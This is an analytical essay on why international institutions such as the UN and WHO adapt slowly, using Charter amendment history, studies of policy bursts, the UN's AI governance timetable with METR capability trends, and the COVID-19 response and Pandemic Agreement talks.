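Baumann and Patz (2026), in *VN-Reform*, a column for the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, argue that the reform has the wrong aim. They want governments to treat the UN as a way to solve clearly named problems rather than concentrate on making it more efficient. No one can tell from a count of abolished posts whether the risk of nuclear war has fallen. But governments would first have to agree on which problems to name, and the United States has just left the main climate treaty. Efficiency may have become the goal partly because rivals can support it without agreeing on anything else.

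Cutting costs can also remove capacity that looks idle but is needed in emergencies. Suppose a unit costs $10 million a year and prepares for a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If its work would prevent $5 billion of damage, it is worth $50 million a year on average, five times its cost. Yet there is an 82% chance that the disaster won't happen in the next twenty years, in which case the unit will have spent $200 million without preventing any damage. In the World Peace Foundation's *Multilateralism for Dark Times*, Alex de Waal describes governments making this mistake in public health. They took progress for granted and felt safe neglecting the systems behind it.

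Spare capacity also makes an office faster. In the simplest queueing model, an office busy 80% of the time has an average of four cases on hand, while one busy 95% of the time has nineteen. Cutting staff to make an organisation more efficient can therefore worsen its slowness, one of the faults critics want to cure.

Any office that does nothing could defend itself with the same argument, so an emergency unit needs a way to prove its worth before a disaster. Regular exercises, in which staff respond to a simulated outbreak or famine, would provide some of the feedback that Barnett and Finnemore find missing. They would also show whether a unit was slow because of its own procedures or because it was waiting for governments' permission.

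Some of the bodies that deal with the gravest risks have so little capacity that there is hardly anything to cut. The Biological Weapons Convention's three-person support unit was too small to have rival departments or layers of management, and the convention's member governments chose to keep it small.

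## Slow adaptation: how fast rules change and how fast risks change

An institution adapts when it changes its rules, tasks, structure or spending in response to a change in the world. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention could double its support unit with one budget decision, which might take months. To send inspectors into laboratories, they would have to negotiate a new agreement and get it through their legislatures. Governments negotiated over inspections for years and gave up.

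### Four ways to adapt

Governments can adapt an institution by amending its charter, adding a new body, reinterpreting an existing mandate or moving money. At the UN, some of these methods are much faster than others.

| Method | Whose agreement it needs | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the Charter | Two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Enlarging the Council from 11 members to 15 | 20 months |
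| Adding a body | Usually a majority in the General Assembly | The scientific panel on AI | 6 months |
| Reinterpreting a mandate | Enough members to act on the new reading | The first armed peacekeeping force, in 1956 | 11 days |
| Moving money | The Assembly, or officials who manage a fund | Grants from the UN's emergency relief fund | Often days |

The times start with the first formal decision, so they leave out the years of argument that may come before it.

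The quicker methods usually achieve less. Extra money doesn't give inspectors a right of entry, and a new reading of a mandate lasts only as long as powerful members tolerate it. The General Assembly can create new bodies, but it can't give them the power to bind states because it has no such power itself.

### Why the Charter is hard to amend

Path dependence means that early choices make later change harder, even after the reasons for those choices have gone. Hanrieder (2014), in *Gradual change in international organisations*, recalls that the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen called history "inefficient" when institutions, for internal reasons, don't keep up with changes in states' preferences and power.

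Rules can be slow to change because countries need to move together. Suppose ten countries use an old arrangement, and each gains 1 for every other country that uses it, or 9 in all. A new arrangement would give each country 1.5 per partner, or 13.5 if they all moved. But a country that moved alone would get nothing, and a country is better off moving only once at least four others have moved. The ten may therefore stay with the old arrangement indefinitely, which economists call lock-in. This is not always a mistake, because if each country also lost 5 by moving, it would end up with only 8.5 and be right to stay, even though countries starting afresh would choose the new arrangement.

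Power can also cause lock-in when the states that gain from a rule control the procedure for changing it. Under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment needs votes from two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, now 129 of 193. Two-thirds of the members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It then binds every member, even those that opposed it. A permanent member can block an amendment simply by not ratifying it.

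Article 109 lets two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council call a conference to review the whole Charter, and the veto doesn't apply to that decision. But the conference's proposals would need the same ratifications as any other amendment. The drafters expected governments to consider a review within about ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to consider when that would be, but the conference has never met.

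Governments have amended the UN Charter only three times. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, in 1965 it adjusted a number in Article 109 to match the larger Security Council, and in 1971 it enlarged the Economic and Social Council again. The last amendment took effect in 1973, and none of the three changed the veto.

Permanent members that don't support a reform at first may still ratify it. In 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Security Council, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five permanent members had ratified the change by the end of August 1965. The UN's membership had more than doubled since 1945, mostly through decolonisation, and both sides in the Cold War wanted the new members' support. The five also lost little by the change, because they kept their vetoes.

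No later attempt to reform the Security Council has succeeded. The Assembly set up a working group in 1993. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed six new permanent seats and four elected ones. The African Union wanted six new permanent seats with the veto and five elected ones. A group that included Italy and Pakistan wanted ten new seats, all elected. None of the three drafts came to a vote. Formal negotiations began in 2009 and have continued from one Assembly session to the next.

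The permanent members' control over ratification doesn't fully explain why Security Council reform has stalled, because no plan has got far enough for them to block it. The African group has 54 members. If all of them oppose a plan, it can lose only ten other votes and still reach the required 129. Italy doesn't want Germany to get a permanent seat, and Pakistan doesn't want India to get one. Most governments say the Council needs reform, but they prefer the existing Council to one that promotes their rivals.

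### Changing practice without changing the text

Article 23 of the UN Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members of the Security Council. The government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971 after a General Assembly vote. Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991 after President Boris Yeltsin sent the Secretary-General a letter and nobody objected. Since the 1940s the Council has let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, although Article 27 requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", which could mean that an abstention blocks a decision.

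Peacekeeping is a bigger change, since the Charter never mentions it. In the autumn of 1956, Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. Britain and France vetoed resolutions in the Security Council, so the General Assembly took over. On 4 November it gave the Secretary-General 48 hours to submit a plan for an international force, and the first troops reached Egypt on 15 November. But the force depended on Egypt's consent, which Egypt withdrew in May 1967. The troops left, and war broke out in June.

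Other international bodies have adapted quickly too. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and Soviet officials were slow to tell other countries. By September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted a treaty that requires early notice of such accidents, and it took effect in October. The IMF lost its original job when fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s. It took on a new one, lending to countries in crisis, and in 1978 its members amended its Articles to allow floating rates.

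The old charters evidently leave a good deal of room for change. In most of these cases the strongest members wanted the change or didn't mind it. At Suez, Britain and France did mind, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted them to leave.

### Steady change or rare bursts

Suez and Chernobyl also suggest that institutions tend to change suddenly, under the pressure of events. *Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2017) tested this on five organisations with broad agendas between 1980 and 2015: the UN, the European Union, the African Union, the Organization of American States and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation. It found that all five had long periods of stability and short periods of dramatic change.

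The idea, known as punctuated equilibrium, comes from research on American politics. Policymakers can attend to only a few problems at once, and rules and disagreements make it hard to act. Unsolved problems therefore build up until the pressure overcomes these obstacles and forces a large correction. Suppose the need for change grows by 1 unit a year. An organisation that acts as soon as the gap reaches 1 makes a small change every year. One that acts only when the gap reaches 10 does nothing for nine years and then makes a change of 10. Both change at the same average rate, but the second is usually several years out of date.

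For a draft of the study, Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2016) collected 18,523 formal decisions, such as resolutions, including 10,517 from the UN General Assembly. A computer program sorted them by keywords into 16 topics, such as security and human rights. The researchers then calculated how much each main topic's share of an organisation's decisions changed from year to year. They reasoned that if organisations adjusted smoothly, the changes would form a bell curve, but they found more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would have.

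They measured this with a statistic called L-kurtosis, which is 0.123 for a bell curve and higher when extreme changes are more common. They also ranked the organisations by "institutional friction": how many members must agree to a decision, how many members there are, and how much they differ in wealth, size, culture and type of government.

| Organisation | Friction score | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
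| European Union | 4 | 0.228 |
| Organization of American States | 6 | 0.301 |
| African Union | 8 | 0.305 |
| Organization of Islamic Cooperation | 11 | 0.345 |
| United Nations | 13 | 0.355 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.93, though with only five organisations, one unusual case could change it a lot. National governments also change in bursts. The figures for lawmaking in Denmark, Belgium and the United States range from 0.25 to 0.29, not far below the UN's.

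The UN's figure fell from 0.46 before 1991 to 0.22 afterwards. The end of the Cold War is the obvious explanation, since the Assembly's voting rules stayed the same and its membership grew. This is some of the better evidence that relations between the powers matter more than institutional design. The Organization of American States fits the theory less well. Its members became more alike as dictatorships fell, which should have smoothed its agenda, but its figure rose slightly. The researchers point to new quarrels over trade and American influence, but they reached this explanation after seeing the result.

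*Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)*, a larger study by Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2023), found the same pattern. Research assistants classified nearly 37,000 decisions from 13 organisations by hand, and the correlation between friction and bursts was 0.73. But the European Union, the smoothest of the five organisations in the draft, was now among the more uneven. The draft had counted only its directives, while the new data also included regulations and other decisions, so an organisation's ranking seems to depend on which types of decision researchers count.

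Both studies measure what organisations pay attention to, not whether they reform. An assembly can pass twenty resolutions on a war without changing how it deals with wars. In the larger study, only 3.6% of decisions concerned an organisation's own basic rules and structure. Events may also come in bursts. Financial crises and invasions are sudden, so even an organisation that responded to them perfectly would have an uneven agenda. Bursts in the agenda therefore can't measure friction on their own, although the correlation between the two suggests that friction plays a part.

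The larger study also casts doubt on the idea of general paralysis. The organisations' total output mostly grew, and Lundgren and colleagues see no consistent sign of a crisis after 2010. However, the share of decisions that were not legally binding rose from about 20% in the 1980s to 48% after 2000.

### What policymakers expect

Some of the people who work on these problems doubt that governments will act before a disaster. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, report interviews with 16 people whose jobs involved policy on AI or biotechnology. They included civil servants at the UN, the European Commission, the British government and the US Congress, as well as people from companies and campaigning groups. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Nathan and Hyams looked for patterns in the transcripts and grouped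 them into four themes:

- **Scepticism.** Interviewees in many different jobs thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several expected improvements only after a disaster.
- **Realism.** They blamed rivalry between states, short-term incentives and lack of time. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".
- **Influence.** They thought individuals could still make a difference, especially before governments had taken fixed positions. One had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which directed a significant sum to research on ethics.
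- **Governance outside government.** Many placed more hope in scientists' codes of conduct, research funders and investors than in new state institutions.

In late 2019 a senior expert who had advised governments predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened, when it would be too late. COVID-19 was spreading within weeks. Even with that experience, governments didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025.

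Nathan and Hyams distinguish risks that governments neglect by accident from those they neglect because of military competition, economic competition or elections. A better procedure or a well-chosen phrase can help when a risk is neglected because no department is responsible for it. Problems rooted in competition seem harder to them, because solving them may mean confronting powerful interests that resist change. This distinction resembles the debate over whether institutional design or power is to blame, and it suggests that each side is right about some of the failures.

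Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are. Even if the sample were random and eight of the 16 people held an opinion, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Nathan and Hyams didn't sample randomly. They started with people they trusted and asked them to suggest others, so the interviewees may well think alike. Not all of them worked on catastrophic risks, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim that their findings apply to policymakers in general. The interviews are evidence of what some well-placed people believed, and those people could be wrong about how reform happens.

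### When the first disaster may be the last

The historical record partly supports them. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the UN followed the Second. Horror at gas attacks in the trenches contributed to the taboo against chemical weapons, and the IAEA grew out of the fear that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

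Institutions can be slow to respond even after a crisis. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons ten years after the first large gas attack at Ypres. The IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima, with much weaker powers than the American plan of 1946 had proposed. People also remember the disasters that led to new institutions better than those that led to nothing.

Governments can learn from a disaster only if enough people and institutions survive it. Suppose one in five disasters of a certain kind would make recovery impossible. If governments reform only after the first one, there is a 20% chance that they will never be able to reform, however good their plans are. If it takes two disasters to convince them, the chance is 36%.

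History makes this strategy look safer than it is. Nathan and Hyams note that people tend to judge how likely something is by counting past cases. No one would be alive to count a human extinction, so the record contains only disasters that humanity survived, many of which led to useful reforms.

A near miss can sometimes prompt new rules without a disaster, as when the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the test ban treaty. But governments can learn only from near misses they know about, and the public didn't hear about the 1983 false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dealt with until the 1990s.

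Scientific evidence can also be enough to make governments act before a disaster. Chesterman treats the Montreal Protocol as an exception to his rule. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the treaty in 1987, before the damage had caused a disaster. But the hole was a visible sign of damage, and the remedy was fairly cheap. It would be harder to get early action on a risk that had no early symptoms or was expensive to remedy.

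### The UN's timetable for AI

AI is a good test of speed because the UN started from almost nothing and the dates are clear.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Guterres sets up an advisory body of experts |
| September 2024 | The advisory body publishes its final report, and governments promise a scientific panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly creates both |
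| 3 March 2026 | The panel holds its first meeting |
| 1 July 2026 | The panel publishes a preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Governments hold the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second dialogue planned, in New York |
| September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact planned |

The advisory body had a strong case for a universal forum. Chesterman, its principal researcher, cites its finding that only seven countries were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred were party to none. But he recalls that when governments discussed the subject in 2024, "there was no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

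They then took 11 months to create the panel they had promised, partly because they disagreed about who should influence it. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and a larger role in nominating experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that didn't explain how the panel should write its own rules. The Charter lets the Assembly create such bodies by an ordinary resolution, so it didn't cause any of this delay.

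The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report four months after its first meeting, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took almost two years to produce its first assessment. The *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI but may find it is too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added that capabilities were outpacing "governments' ability to adapt", as reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

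More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the Geneva dialogue, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted human rights law as a basis for governing AI, while the statement by the main group of developing countries didn't mention human rights. Governments agreed more on widening access to the technology. They said little in their statements about where to deal with threats to peace and security.

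On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to lead the next round, which has a harder task. They have to find "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI in time for the September 2027 review, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Even if they succeed, almost four years will have passed since Guterres set up the advisory body, and the process has no mandate to produce binding rules.

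### Ten times a year

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. A task's length is the estimated time it takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

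Progress was slower in METR's original data from 2019 to 2025, when the length doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). The table applies both rates to the UN's timetable.

| Period | Months | Growth if the length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dialogue to second | 10 | 7 times | 3 times |
| Preliminary report to the Compact's review | 14 | 15 times | 4 times |
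| Advisory body to the panel's first meeting | 28 | 220 times | 16 times |

For the last row, the true value is probably between the two figures, because the period includes some of the slower years. Even at the slower rate, by the time governments review the Compact, models will be able to complete tasks several times as long as those the panel's first report could consider.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If 3.6 months is off by up to 10%, yearly growth is between 8 and 13 times. The task lengths are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. In January 2026, METR had measured human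 times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

Success at METR's tasks also doesn't carry over fully to other work. Models do best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

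A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, which take about 18 months at the current rate. If the gap stayed constant, real work would reach today's benchmark results in that time, which is less than the UN took to get from its advisory body to the panel's first meeting. However, Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

The comparison shows that a yearly report on AI will describe systems that newer ones have already overtaken. It doesn't show that AI becomes ten times as dangerous each year, because danger also depends on what people use the models for, how well they control them, and which abilities matter for causing harm. It also doesn't show that governments must write rules ten times as fast. A speed limit doesn't need revising whenever carmakers build a faster engine, and a rule that developers must prove a model safe before releasing it could likewise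 stay the same while the tests changed.

The European Union, individual countries and smaller groups such as the G7 also move at their own pace and have adopted their own rules or principles. The UN can add agreement among nearly all states, and it has spent most of its time since 2023 setting up forums to seek that agreement.

### The case for taking time

Slow procedures also have benefits. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete an assessment, which the Council on Foreign Relations says allows extensive review. Governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, so they can't easily disown the results. The AI panel reports every year and can issue short briefs in between, which get less scrutiny. Four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, which makes thorough review more valuable.

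Lawmakers who act quickly can also write bad rules. Chesterman mentions an American computer crime law of 1984 that, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with their spouse. The Security Council made similar mistakes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed its resolution on terrorist financing 17 days later and rapidly expanded a list of suspects whose assets every country had to freeze. Those listed could not appeal to an independent body. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's version of the sanctions for two of them, and in 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases.

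Chesterman also recalls a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulators can change a technology's course easily while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become expensive. Waiting for evidence is sensible if a mistake can be corrected later, but much less so if the harm would be permanent.

Caution makes most sense for rules that later governments will struggle to change. Delegates at San Francisco finished the UN Charter in nine weeks, and the veto it created has lasted more than eighty years. A panel that reports annually is much easier to correct, so governments risked little by setting it up quickly and could have done so sooner.

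The argument from legitimacy does little to justify how slowly the Security Council has changed. Its members have had more than thirty years to consult since the General Assembly set up a working group on Council reform, and Africa still has no permanent seat.

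## Pandemics since 2020 as a test of the explanations

COVID-19 spread around the world in about ten weeks, much faster than governments usually change international rules. It also tested the other explanations, because stopping it required rivals to cooperate, a secretariat to act quickly, and hospitals, factories and food suppliers to keep working.

The COVID-19 pandemic's early history is unusually well documented. In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked for an independent review, and the WHO's Director-General chose Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to organise it. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) draws on published studies, interviews and the WHO's internal correspondence. The Panel was not entirely detached from the events, since one of its 13 members, the doctor Zhong Nanshan, had announced on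 Chinese television in January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people.

### What the WHO can require of governments

The main rules are the International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members rewrote in 2005 after an outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. They are legally binding. Under the version in force in 2020, a government that learned of an urgent and unusual outbreak had 48 hours to assess it. It then had 24 hours to notify the WHO if the outbreak met at least two of four criteria:

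- It had a serious effect on public health.
- It was unusual or unexpected.
- It carried a significant risk of international spread.
- It carried a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

The Director-General could then declare a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alert available at the time. The Director-General had to consult the affected government and a committee of outside experts, but made the final decision.

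| Subject | Duty of governments | What the WHO can do if a government doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an outbreak | Notify the WHO and answer its questions | Share information from other sources, if the risk is serious enough |
| Admitting experts | None | Negotiate for permission |
| Restricting travel and trade | Go no further than health protection requires | Ask the government to reconsider |
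| Responding to a declared emergency | None | Make recommendations |

### Do governments want the same thing?

Benvenisti (2020), in *The WHO—Destined to Fail?*, argues that the WHO's founders gave it no means of monitoring governments or enforcing its rules because they saw global health as a coordination problem. But a government may want to hide an outbreak to protect its trade and tourism, or to keep masks and vaccines for itself.

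Those losses can be large. In 2015 South Korea had 185 cases of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and lost $2.6 billion in tourism revenue, according to the Panel. Suppose a government finds a cluster of cases with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a serious epidemic, in which case early reporting would save the country $10 billion. The expected saving is therefore $1 billion. If reporting also costs $2.6 billion in tourism, a government that considers only its own country will not report the cluster, even if an epidemic would cost the rest of the world trillions.

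Benvenisti adds that pandemics are too rare for governments to build trust by dealing with each other repeatedly. He cites an American estimate that an influenza pandemic has a 4% chance of starting in any year, or about one every 25 years. Countries also differ in how vulnerable they are, so they disagree about how much each should do.

His main example of a better approach is the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The WHO, then led by the former Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland, gathered information without waiting for governments, issued travel warnings and publicly shamed China into cooperating. Even some of its supporters thought it had exceeded its mandate. When members rewrote the regulations, rich countries wanted the WHO to have more information but little say over their border restrictions, and developing countries wanted the reverse. The new rules protected everyone's sovereignty.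 The WHO could use unofficial reports, but only after consulting the government concerned, and it usually had to reveal its source, which could put off whistleblowers.

SARS was also easier to stop than COVID-19. People with SARS didn't pass it on until several days after they fell ill, so isolating patients worked well, and the outbreak ended after 8,096 cases. It is hard to know how much Brundtland's boldness helped end the outbreak. Some lawyers judged the 2005 regulations much more favourably than Benvenisti does, as a historic advance on the 1969 rules.

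Benvenisti blames the WHO's failures on the member states that designed the organization and have shown no will to redesign it, rather than on its staff. His argument about faulty design is therefore partly about political will.

### From Wuhan to a global emergency

The Panel's chronology covers the period from the first cases that doctors noticed to the point where most governments took the virus seriously.

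| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from an unusual pneumonia case to a private laboratory |
| 30–31 December | The city alerts its hospitals, the press reports it, and the WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 3 January 2020 | China gives the WHO initial information about 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO officially alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public |
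| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus is spreading between people |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's expert committee splits over declaring an emergency, and Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | The Director-General declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | The WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

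Initial detection worked well. On 31 December the WHO heard about the outbreak in three ways: Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to ask about it, a monitoring system picked up a translated news report, and the WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the city. None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government, which supports Kreienkamp and Pegram's case for overlapping sources of information.

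The next three weeks went less well. A Wuhan laboratory had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by 2 January, nine days before any sequence became public. WHO staff didn't reach Wuhan until 20 January. Benvenisti's argument fits these delays, since the WHO could ask for information and access but couldn't insist on either. Concealment doesn't explain every delay, though. The Panel thinks that spread between people looked likely by the end of December, but that the evidence was not yet definitive.

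The WHO's own caution also caused delay. It told governments that the virus might be spreading between people and advised health workers to protect themselves, but the Panel thinks it could have told governments to assume such spread until evidence showed otherwise. The staff were following their usual practice of basing advice on the balance of evidence, which suits most outbreaks but not a fast respiratory virus. This resembles Barnett and Finnemore's point that general rules can fail in particular conditions.

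*The WHO in the Age of the Coronavirus*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, lists five disorders of the WHO, including bureaucratic pathologies, inflexible emergency declarations and overdependence on states. In 2020 the Director-General could either declare an emergency or not, with no lower level of alarm for an outbreak on which experts disagreed. The Panel concludes that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the Director-General declared one.

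### The lost month

When the committee recommended declaring an emergency on 30 January, it said countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated patients and traced their contacts. Most governments did little until March. The Panel calls February "a lost month" and says governments delayed because they didn't grasp the threat and because waiting seemed cheaper than acting.

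Outside China, reported cases rose from 98 on 30 January to about 37,000 on 11 March, doubling roughly every five days. At that rate, cases would have tripled during the WHO's eight-day delay in declaring the emergency. They grew about 380-fold in the six weeks after the declaration. These figures are rough, because many countries at first tested only people with symptoms who had recently been to Wuhan. Even so, national governments' delay in acting looks far more harmful than the WHO's delay in declaring the emergency. An earlier declaration might not have helped much, since most governments failed to act on the one they got.

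The Panel compared 28 countries and found that China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam had tried to stop the virus completely, with much better results than countries that waited. Several of the six had learned from SARS or MERS. Fast and slow governments alike had the same WHO, regulations and warnings, so the WHO's design can't explain why some did better than others. It can only help explain why the slower ones faced no pressure to catch up.

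Measures of preparedness didn't predict the difference either. The United States scored highest overall on the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking, but had one of the worst early outbreaks. The Panel thinks such rankings gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt.

Governments had also received plenty of advice on preparing for pandemics. Between the influenza pandemic of 2009 and COVID-19, at least 11 panels and commissions wrote 16 reports, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. One commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year. The Panel expected the world to lose $10 trillion of output by the end of 2021, enough to fund that proposal for more than 2,000 years. The extra spending might not have prevented COVID-19, but it would have been worthwhile even if it had reduced the losses only slightly.

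### Masks, vaccines and money

Kreienkamp and Pegram class vaccine development as mostly complicated, but they treat the spread of the virus, people's behaviour and the effects on trade and food as complex.

COVID-19 vaccine development went remarkably well. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit founded in 2017, was funding early vaccine candidates by 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. In April, experts thought it optimistic to expect a vaccine within 12 to 18 months. Britain authorised one on 2 December, 326 days after the virus's genome became public.

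The effects on trade were harder to control. Lockdowns and border closures disrupted supply chains, and UN officials warned that measures against the virus could cause a food crisis. The WHO had no authority over most of this. By April 2020, 75 countries had also restricted exports of medical supplies and medicines, much as rice exporters had restricted their sales in 2008.

Complexity explains the warnings of a food crisis better than it explains the export controls on masks. Few governments meant to disrupt food supplies elsewhere when they closed their borders, and a better understanding of how closures affect those supplies might have helped them avoid it. Governments that restricted mask exports could easily see that other countries would go short, but they put their own hospitals first. This was a conflict of interest rather than a failure to understand the system.

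Vaccine supply illustrates the same problem. By spring 2021 several rich countries had secured enough doses to cover their populations twice, while fewer than one person in a hundred in the poorest countries had received a first dose. COVAX, a programme that the WHO and its partners set up to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. A shortage of factories and raw materials was partly to blame, but rich countries had bought much of the early supply before COVAX had enough money to compete. Distribution was a largely complicated task that went wrong for political reasons. Kreienkamp and Pegram warned in 2020 that powerful countries were trying to corner the market.

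Their article also reports that the WHO had asked for $31.3 billion to help low- and middle-income countries but was still $27.9 billion (89%) short at the end of July 2020. By November, a single American agency had invested $14 billion in developing, making and buying COVID-19 products. Governments could evidently find large sums quickly, but each preferred to spend them on its own population, as one would expect in a collective action problem. This national spending still helped other countries, because a vaccine that works in one country works in others.

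### New rules and an unfinished treaty

In June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the regulations, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that hadn't opted out. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm, and governments have promised to improve poorer countries' access to medical products and money. But they didn't adopt the Panel's recommendation to give the WHO the power to investigate outbreaks at short notice. The United States rejected the amendments before it left the organisation.

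The Panel had also called for a pandemic treaty within six months, but the Assembly took four years to adopt the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it and 11 abstained. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Sixty countries must ratify it, and they can't begin until governments adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, as Buder explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a series of reports for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The agreement also denies WHO staff any power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

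Under the annex, countries would share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers that used them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their output, at least half of it as a donation.

The exchange is difficult partly because its two sides happen at different times. A country hands over the pathogen at the start of an outbreak and receives vaccines months later, if at all, and it can't take back a genetic sequence once companies have copied it. After what happened in 2021, African governments have good reason to want binding promises before they share pathogens.

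On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. In July they discussed two models, both of which would use binding contracts, existing sequence databases and a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO.

| | African "federated" model | European "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | National and regional centres, linked by a catalogue that the WHO hosts | A global system under the WHO, with national arrangements alongside it |
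| Terms of access | Users commit to sharing benefits first | Some terms are mandatory and others voluntary |
| Sharing outside the system | Closed off as far as possible | Allowed on terms that both sides accept |

According to Buder, the two models for pathogen sharing differ fundamentally over where to keep pathogens and data and over when the duty to share benefits begins. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, reports the African group's objection that parallel channels could preserve the arrangements that failed during COVID-19. If a company can get the same sequence elsewhere without promising anything, it has little reason to sign a contract.

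There is also a case for open access. When Chinese scientists published the SARS-CoV-2 genome in January 2020, laboratories everywhere could start work on tests and vaccines without asking permission. Companies could avoid delays by signing contracts before an outbreak, but scientists who had never signed one might want to work on an unexpected virus.

The September talks were about more basic questions. Many countries, particularly developed ones, wanted governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Others wanted to assess the risk first, because scientists sometimes find new pathogens in remote places that don't yet threaten anyone. Some developing-country delegates refused to accept a legal duty to share pathogens unless their countries received benefits in early outbreaks as well as in declared pandemics. This account comes from *WHO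 Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), which relies heavily on those delegates.

The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026). But both sides described the September session as calm and still didn't reach consensus. Their interests differ. Countries with large drug companies would bear most of the cost of sharing vaccines, while countries without them fear that they will again be the last to get vaccines.

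The Assembly can adopt the agreement without unanimity, so the voting rule isn't the main obstacle. But a majority can't force the countries where manufacturers are based to ratify it, and the exchange would be of little use without them.

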